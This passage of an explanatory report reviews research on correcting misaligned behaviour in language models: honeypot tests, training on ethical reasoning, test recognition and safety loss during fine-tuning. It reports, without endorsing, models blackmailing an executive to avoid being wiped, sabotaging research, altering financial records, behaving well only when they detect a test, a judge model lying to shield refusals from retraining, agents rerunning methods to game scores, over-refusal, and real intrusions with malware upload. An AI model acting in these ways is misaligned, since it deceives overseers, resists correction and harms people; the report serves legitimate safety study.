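| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Games not used before |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for errors |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions and repeated pushback |

### What carried over

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect beyond the benchmarks used to develop them, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. So the improvement carried over to new tests, though its size varied and beating an untrained model is a low standard.

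Chen and colleagues next used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the methods they chose. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the worst moment in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

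The size of the improvement depended on the type of failure. For planted instructions, the three-turn score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closed about 86% of the gap to the safest score, close to the 79% closed on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which closed only about 28% of the gap, although the same method closed 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, since a single lie can give a whole conversation a bad audit score. Still, a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought deception was nearly solved.

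The last part of the search also added little. For both of these failures, a method from the middle of the rankings did about as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues had too few methods to tell whether the benchmarks had stopped providing useful information, the small models couldn't get much safer, or progress had slowed.

The methods also worked on larger models, from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The researchers repeated the training on the larger models, so the result shows that the training recipe transfers. A developer can therefore search for the best recipe on a small model, with less compute, and then apply it to a large one.

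### When agents had only one benchmark

The gains depended on having several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents working on the planted-instructions failure a single benchmark to improve. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The method would have received a score of zero if all three benchmarks had been scored together in the usual way.

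The researchers repeated the experiment on disguised harmful requests with three teams of eight agents, each team working to improve scores on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on benchmarks it had not been developed on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams.

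Using a single benchmark also encouraged refusal. For two of the teams, the methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed more of the gap than the ones they accepted (80% against 29% for one team, and 95% against 43% for the other). In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

In this experiment, the agents never trained on the test items, but they chose their methods by the test score dozens of times, which was enough to make the score a poor predictor of performance on anything else. A paper that reports a large improvement on one benchmark may have the same problem.

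### More examples did not help, but the loss did

For each failure, the higher-scoring methods generally used no more training data than the others. Chen and colleagues could work out the number of training examples for 1,449 of the methods, and the median ranged from about 300 for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Power seeking was the only clear exception, with the weakest tenth of methods averaging 286 examples and the strongest tenth 530. The methods also differed in many other ways, so adding examples while keeping the rest of a method the same might still help.

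The choice of loss made a bigger difference, at least for sycophancy in a small Qwen model. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap using public datasets, and 4.5% when they could construct any examples. Another group could also use a loss that compares the model's full token probabilities with those of a frozen copy. With this loss, they could train the model to respond to a user pressing it to agree more like the copy would without that pressure. That group closed 18.7% of the gap, and agents with no restriction on the method closed 26.4%.

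The comparison is a useful warning, although it covers one failure in one model, with only one run per condition. An example answer gives one preferred token at each step, while the frozen copy gives a probability for every possible token. Even many well-chosen examples may be a weak signal for correcting a habit like giving in to the user.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores per failure, so the result is stronger evidence that many attempts help than that agents have better ideas. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by re-running an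 unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these cases.

### Ten failures at once

Fixing one failure can worsen another, and a benchmark that tests only one failure wouldn't show this. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long searches on larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and used Petri audits to score every attempt on ten kinds of harm together. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B.

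Every kind of harm decreased, but by very different amounts. The best accepted version of the 32B model closed 54% of the gap for sexual content but only 9% for practical help with causing harm. Of the 340 attempts on that model, 116 improved all ten kinds, while 135 made practical help with harm at least slightly worse. A correction can spread across kinds of harm when the search requires it, but training that reduces most of them may still fail to reduce the one a developer cares about most.

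Over-refusal was the main limit here too. One version of the 32B model had an overall score of 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted version, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that search.

### A nearly finished Claude model

Chen and colleagues tested a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual training. They asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to fix all ten failures by creating training examples, without changing the training method. The agent tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released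 Opus 4.8.

Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favors the small dataset, because the production procedure has to do much more than correct ten failures. The agent also used Petri audits to choose among its datasets, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit, with no hidden benchmark at this stage. The result is good evidence that a few thousand examples can greatly change how a frontier model behaves in such conversations, but weaker evidence that they can replace the rest of its training, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

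The researchers list other limits. Their approach needs failures that someone can already measure, and some of the most worrying ones may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Benchmarks and simulated audits only approximate real use. The capability checks covered three areas, so the training may have damaged abilities they didn't test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally undergo.

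## Can a model pass the test and keep the wider fault?

Chen and colleagues found that when agents tuned their training methods to one benchmark, the gains mostly disappeared on others. Anthropic had already seen a version of this problem in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, compares several ways of correcting one serious failure. Some of these methods got the model to pass the test without improving its behavior elsewhere.

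### The blackmail tests

In the original scenario, the model is an email agent at a fictional company and has a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails it reads show that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model could threaten to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs.

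Anthropic later wrote two more kinds of scenario, one where the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and one where it can frame a user for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to do something seriously wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, as a result, the model treated a prompt in an unfamiliar setting as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text. Many of those characters come from science fiction and behave badly. This explanation fits the results of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems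 to have been tied partly to a character named Claude, though the model still misbehaved often under that name.

They also considered whether some other part of the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They argue against this partly because further reinforcement learning improved the model's conduct. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is a weak test of whether training on coding or other skills had contributed.

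### Good conduct without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to correct the model by training it on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, the model responded, and a judge discarded every response in which the model took the harmful action that the scenario invited. In one transcript that was kept, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to lose its job to a rival system. Staff hint in emails that it could tamper with the rival, and it declines.

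Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though they contained 30 million tokens of good behaviour in nearly the same situations. Part of the reason may be that the model wrote the answers itself. It already behaved well in most such scenarios, so the transcripts were fairly probable before training, which left little to correct.

Harmless demonstrations can even make a model worse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, a 2026 paper, fine-tuned a model on records of AI agents carrying out innocent tasks. Before this training, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of tests. Afterward, it did so in 11.0% when Claude had written the records and 15.5% when Gemini had. Blackmail stayed near zero. Claude and Gemini were given the same instructions and tasks, so the difference between their results must have come from how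 they carried out the tasks. A filter that looks for harmful actions would not catch this.

Kutasov and colleagues next changed the answers by generating them with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instruction before training, much as OpenAI did with its policy text in deliberative alignment. The model declined the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it spent more of the answer explaining why. In one of the new transcripts, it points out that altering performance data would be falsification, says that its managers' measure is unfair, and decides to raise this through the proper channels.

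Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3%. Several of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the gain didn't come from having more examples. Increasing the data to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation prompting, training on well-behaved answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, and this reduced misconduct further. This result fits the usual explanation of inoculation, since the instruction makes a good answer less probable and training then pushes the model harder towards it.

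The "reasoning" in all these examples is the explanation the model gives in its answer, because the researchers had turned off its hidden reasoning. The added instruction probably changed more than these explanations. Answers written under it may also propose different actions, such as reporting a concern, and may differ in length and tone. The drop from 15% to 3% shows that better answers matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the explanations caused the improvement.

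### Advice to people in a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or getting around some form of oversight, and the model gives advice. The question about the mother's house is close to this type. None of the dataset's scenarios show an AI facing temptation, whereas in the test the AI itself has the dilemma and has to act on it using tools.

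In one example, a user protects a regional power grid from cyberattacks. Staff must approve any automated defence that affects more than 10% of the network, and the attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because the choice belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers and whether the approval process could be faster. It also suggests letting the software take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve the large ones.

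Sonnet 4 wrote the data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and a fair amount is at stake.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and rewrite it to sound more like a real person, for example by removing a user's habit of introducing themselves by name.
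5. Write a first answer under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the whole exchange to a fresh copy of the model, along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

Here is how the datasets compare:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
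| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (30 million) | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. Skipping the prompt rewriting in step 4 made no clear difference (2%), but skipping the answer rewriting in step 6 removed nearly all the benefit. The subject of the conversations therefore can't explain the improvement, since the unrevised answers gave advice on the same kinds of dilemma. The improvement also didn't require a stronger teacher model, because Sonnet 4 was trained on its own revised answers.

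Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions in training. This is plausible, and the transcripts support it. After the advice training, the model in the Kyle scenario considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and accepts that the company's leaders are entitled to replace it. But they do not report the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train on the revised advice with the explanations deleted.

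### What a trained-on test can still show

The honeypot scores alone can't distinguish the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like data from the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice. Anthropic's automated audit can, because it covers many other kinds of situation. On an older version of that audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like data. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on the audit's measures.

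Training on a test can leave the general fault as common as before and also stop the test from revealing it. Suppose half of all attempted repairs fix the general fault and half fix only the tested situations. On a test kept out of training, suppose a general repair passes 95% of the time and a narrow one 10%. A pass then raises the probability that the repair is general from 50% to about 90%. If the developer has trained on the test, a narrow repair also passes 95% of the time, so a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

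Anthropic's released models offer a rougher comparison. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on test-like honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in only two of about 52,000 prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic instead trained Claude Opus 4.5 on conversations about users' dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

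This fits the argument, but Opus 4.5 is also a larger and later model, and Anthropic changed much else between the two models. Sonnet 4.5 also improved outside the honeypots, doing better than earlier Claude models on every measure of harmful independent action in the automated audit. Other parts of its training may have produced that broader improvement, and the comparison with Opus 4.5 shows only that a good deal of misconduct remained.

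Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair for requests in the past tense is a good example. Blackmail is different because the scenario stands for every situation in which an agent might harm someone to reach its goal. A developer who trains on that scenario has fixed the model's behavior there, but not necessarily in the other situations.

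It is hard to tell in advance whether a fault is narrow or wide. A weakness to one phrasing may turn out to be a weakness to unusual phrasing in general, so even a narrow repair needs a second test that the developer hasn't used in making it. In experiments where researchers planted a bad behaviour in a model, the behaviour remained after training against the triggers they knew of.

### Documents and stories

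If the model falls back on what it has read about AI characters, a developer could change what it reads. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been trained to predict text and continued that training on documents written by Claude. Some were blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution. Others were stories that narrated the thoughts of AIs behaving well, often in ordinary but difficult conversations. None were about blackmail. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on general chats.

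A large set of these documents, weighted toward the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the researchers added data, up to about 350 million tokens. A model that blackmails someone in about one run out of five isn't fit for use, so it still needs other training after this.

The document format seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the chats remembered the constitution less accurately and invented more details about it. They suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

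Knowing the constitution is also different from acting on it. The models that recalled it best tended to blackmail less. But they answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. The model had learned about Claude without fully applying the description to itself.

The gains lasted through one round of reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents, and trained them all on harmlessness tasks. The versions that began with better behaviour kept their lead throughout. In a related experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat-based safety tasks. The tools were never useful and the users' requests didn't change, but scores on the honeypot tests improved somewhat faster. This is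 some of the better evidence for the suspected cause, because it suggests that the chat format itself had limited what the model learned.

### The same examples, different lessons

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule, and the documents a model is trained on beforehand can determine which rule it learns from the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on different documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses by valuing affordability, and the other explained the same preference by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

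The first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values more weakly. The chats alone were not enough to determine which lesson either model should draw, and examples of good conduct have the same weakness. A transcript in which an AI declines to sabotage a rival is consistent with honesty, respect for the company's rules, and a habit of avoiding anything that looks like a trap.

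Li and colleagues then applied the method to a version of the blackmail tests. The documents explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement and why an AI that can't verify its situation should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The examples were single exchanges with a user, with no tools. These are the average misconduct rates for two open models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
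|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored close to zero even without the documents. Reading the documents first may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, although a test on which both methods score near zero can't show whether one generalises better.

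This study also gives stronger evidence for including reasons, because it compares them with more detailed rules. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a specification around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one broke them into many smaller rules at about the same length as the second. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the bare rules, so adding detail helped even without explanations. Explanations were better than smaller rules at stopping models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with explanations.

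Giving a model reasons for its rules doesn't always work better than giving it the rules alone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a small open OpenAI model was trained with reinforcement learning on different kinds of constitution. None of the resulting models was egregiously misaligned. But subtle misalignment rose from 1.0% of answers to 32.5% with bare rules and 40.5% with rules grounded in values, so explaining a rule evidently doesn't protect a model if the rest of the training goes wrong.

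### Results at other companies

Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on Anthropic's models, tests and training software, and that they can't fully explain why the documents work. Two other companies have published related experiments, with different results.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a close adaptation of both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The training chats were single exchanges in which users wanted difficult advice. The four tests were quite different from these chats, and included a simulated therapy client with growing delusions, an agent under pressure to meet a target, and a version of the blackmail scenarios. Training on the chats produced mild to large improvements on all four. Training on documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other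 abilities.

Some of those failures would have been easy to mistake for success. The synthetic chats contained no tool use, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. An agent that is unable to send an email may seem safe because it never leaks a secret that way, and it may even invent a principled reason for not trying. Another early dataset showed the model asking for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" The team now searches each dataset for patterns that recur too often and mixes in ordinary chats.

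OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and a second copy on documents about AIs choosing badly, then gave both the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did better, as expected. On most of the realistic chat tests, the two were about equal, and both did at least as well as a third copy trained on neither set. On tests with agents, the three had similar average scores.

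The OpenAI documents described scenarios and the choices AIs made in them, whereas Anthropic's explained a whole character. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents had a much larger effect when examples of good behaviour followed. Either difference could account for the result. It is harder to explain why stories of bad AIs sometimes helped as much as stories of good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made the subject more prominent to the model. The evidence for advice-style chats now comes from two companies, while the evidence for documents is more mixed.

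### When the model recognises a test

Training on honeypots could also teach a model to spot them. The model might then behave well in scenarios that look staged and badly in others, and the developer would see only the good behaviour.

Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was probably in a test. To find out whether this affected its conduct, Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations associated with fiction, fakery and testing, and suppressed them one at a time:

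| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misconduct | Misconduct with recognition suppressed | Misconduct by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to its training data (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing ten random directions caused no misconduct in the first set of scenarios, so the rise wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The 8 to 9% is the worst result from 14 directions, and most of the others gave 5% or less. Still, on scenarios like those it had trained on, suppression could bring Sonnet 4.5 most of the way back to its predecessor's behaviour, while on research sabotage most of the improvement remained. Recognition seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good record, and perhaps a larger part where the test resembles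 the training data, though Anthropic did not test whether the honeypot training caused that recognition.

Discarding runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. It deleted them when one of the testing directions was suppressed.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of making models more alert to tests, including the honeypots. An early version of the model remarked on tests less often, but by the end of training it did so about as much as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects this was partly because it taught the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts, and one possible motive is to test the model. However, suppressing the model's recognition of tests had less influence on Opus 4.5, slightly increasing blackmail and leaving results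 on the other two honeypot tests unchanged.

These findings weaken a headline claim in *Teaching Claude Why*, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic left out full results for an expanded version of these tests because the model had recognised the scenarios too often for its behaviour to be trusted as representative. Opus 4.5's perfect score is better evidence, because that model wasn't trained on similar scenarios and its behaviour depended less on whether it recognised them.

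In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 commented on being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### What later audits found

New Claude models no longer fail the blackmail tests, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). They wrote simulated workplaces, ran models from six companies in them with the auditing tool Petri, and adjusted the scenarios until a model failed. The rates below show that a failure recurs, but they can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tailored the scenarios to some models more than others and ran each model only 20 times.

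In one scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up company files, including a line that shows a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1. In another scenario, a research team overrules an agent's ethical objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs. No Claude model did so secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs and told the team.

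In a third experiment, models judged transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Each judge had to label whether that model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no. When the prompt said that Anthropic would use a "no" label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt said that a "yes" label would be used this way. Giving the judge an explicit option to decline also reduced errors, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

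The transcripts concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, two subjects on which Claude models tend to express strong views, so other companies' models might fail on other subjects. The result still matters for the methods in this report, because many of them rely on a model to label the training data. It also shows a fault that the blackmail test would miss. According to their written reasoning, the judges often gave false answers to protect what they took to be good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues didn't test whether training on ethical reasoning makes this more likely, and the question remains open.

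The most serious failures happened outside any simulation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

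In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their belief that nothing was real, or at least their claim to believe it, served as a reason to go ahead. In the blackmail scenarios, by contrast, recognising a test was associated with good behaviour.

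These failures may also have a different cause from the blackmail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies faulty training tasks, which a model can complete only or most easily by cheating, as an unusually large source of misconduct. In simulations, a Claude model that researchers had deliberately trained on 80 such tasks broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. Kutasov and colleagues had said they did not expect their advice and documents to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

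## Does the correction survive further training?

A correction often weakens when the model is trained further, even if the new data is harmless. Suppose a law firm takes the model that now answers the house question well and fine-tunes it on 5,000 ordinary property letters. The loss for this round covers only the letters, so the probability of "Before" could fall from 0.60 back to 0.05 without increasing the loss.

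### Why harmless data can undo a correction

The new task and the old correction depend on many of the same weights. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data, which is the direction in the weights that raises this loss fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient for the earlier safety examples. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

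If the two gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't check for this. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. A correction that mainly changes the first few words of an answer may be especially easy to lose. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the influence of the much larger original training data.

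Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect of further training on two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. After one pass of training on the Alpaca instructions, the share of 330 harmful requests whose responses received the worst possible harm rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

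Newer open models have the same problem. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row, in all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. On 240 harmful requests, the average harmful-response rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

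Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. The science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tests one task on a fresh model may therefore badly underestimate its effect on a model that has already had other training.

Some of this change is a general decline in refusing. The training that made Llama less safe also cut its refusal rate from 72.4% to 12.3% on a difficult set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

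The damage seems to depend on how unfamiliar the new answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two public instruction datasets, and then on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers did far less harm, which makes sense because those answers were already fairly probable. At the other extreme, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

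A company that controls the fine-tuning process can prevent some of this. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell. They attribute the drop to safeguards OpenAI had added.

### How much a safety score can vary

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know how reliable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open models five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs on answers the models had written themselves, this produced 150 versions. Each version answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model counted how many it fulfilled.

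In the most extreme case, the share of requests that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Scores also changed when the researchers repeated the test on the same model, and they usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for requesting abuse of Asian students in one response and wrote the abuse in another.

Five results spread over nine points suggest a standard deviation of about four points. If a researcher ran two equally safe training recipes once each, with this much variation their scores would differ by at least three points about 60% of the time. Averaging five runs of each would reduce that to about 25%. This is the noisiest case in the study, and rates near zero have less room to vary. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their main comparisons with three seeds, the standard deviations were between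 0.5 and 2.5 points.

This objection therefore doesn't apply to a fall from 74% to 2%, but a claim that one method beats another by three points needs repeated runs. Many papers report only one run because training is expensive. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more informative than single runs of five models.

### Replay

Replay mixes earlier safety examples into the new training data, so that the loss once again depends on the old behaviour. There are two main ways to use the stored examples, and a single formula covers both:

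$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{scores}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the new data and $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the stored safety examples. To compute $L_{\text{scores}}$, the developer first records the raw scores that the earlier model gives to every possible token on those examples, then takes the average squared difference between those scores and the current model's. This term trains the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, whatever that was. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero removes the corresponding term.

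In an early test, Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, with limited success. The examples lowered the model's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 31.8% to about 20 to 22%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that matching the scores worked much better. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half similar-looking harmless requests with answers. They then fine-tuned it on a single harmless task. After training on 5,000 maths problems without replay, the model gave harmful responses to 66.0% of harmful requests. When they also replayed 250 safety examples with score matching, the rate was 0.5%. For a coding task, the rate was 46.4% without replay and 0.5% with it. Replay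 lowered maths accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%.

Another method tested penalises changes to weights that matter for safety, without storing any examples. It left the harmful-response rate at 44.8% after the maths training.

Replaying even a small store of examples during further training can help. In a harder version of the maths test, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training data with harmful examples. The harmful-response rate was 76.7% without replay, 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250. But with 250, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% without replay.

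### Keeping the old behaviour or training it again

It matters which form of replay a developer uses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each form separately and both together. In every round they mixed the same 500 stored examples into the 5,000 task examples. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless lookalikes with full answers. These are the results after three rounds, averaged over three of the six orders:

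| Replay method | Mistral: harmful responses | Mistral: lookalikes refused | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Earlier scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

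Replaying the answers is further safety training. It made Mistral much safer than it was at the start, but also made it refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching the scores mostly preserved the starting model's behavior, including its faults. Mistral still responded harmfully to nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the lookalikes.

A developer who is happy with a newly corrected model therefore has good reason to match its scores during further training. They must record those scores after the correction, because matching earlier ones would pull the model back towards its old behaviour. If the model still needs improvement, replaying good answers makes more sense.

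Storing more harmless examples can limit over-refusal. In two of the orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used both kinds of replay on Mistral with a store split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. The model's refusal rate on the lookalikes fell by 11 and 15 points, while its harmful-response rate rose by about 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

The developer would have missed these differences by testing only the new skills, because Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including no replay. Examining the model's internal representations wouldn't have reliably replaced testing its responses. Score matching kept Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, but the model trained on stored answers was far safer despite a similarity of only 0.72.

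The experiment used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one store size and automated judges, so it leaves open whether the same trade-off holds for a frontier model after much longer training. At Anthropic, the gains from training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through a round of reinforcement learning on harmlessness, but that round had a related aim.

### Which examples to replay

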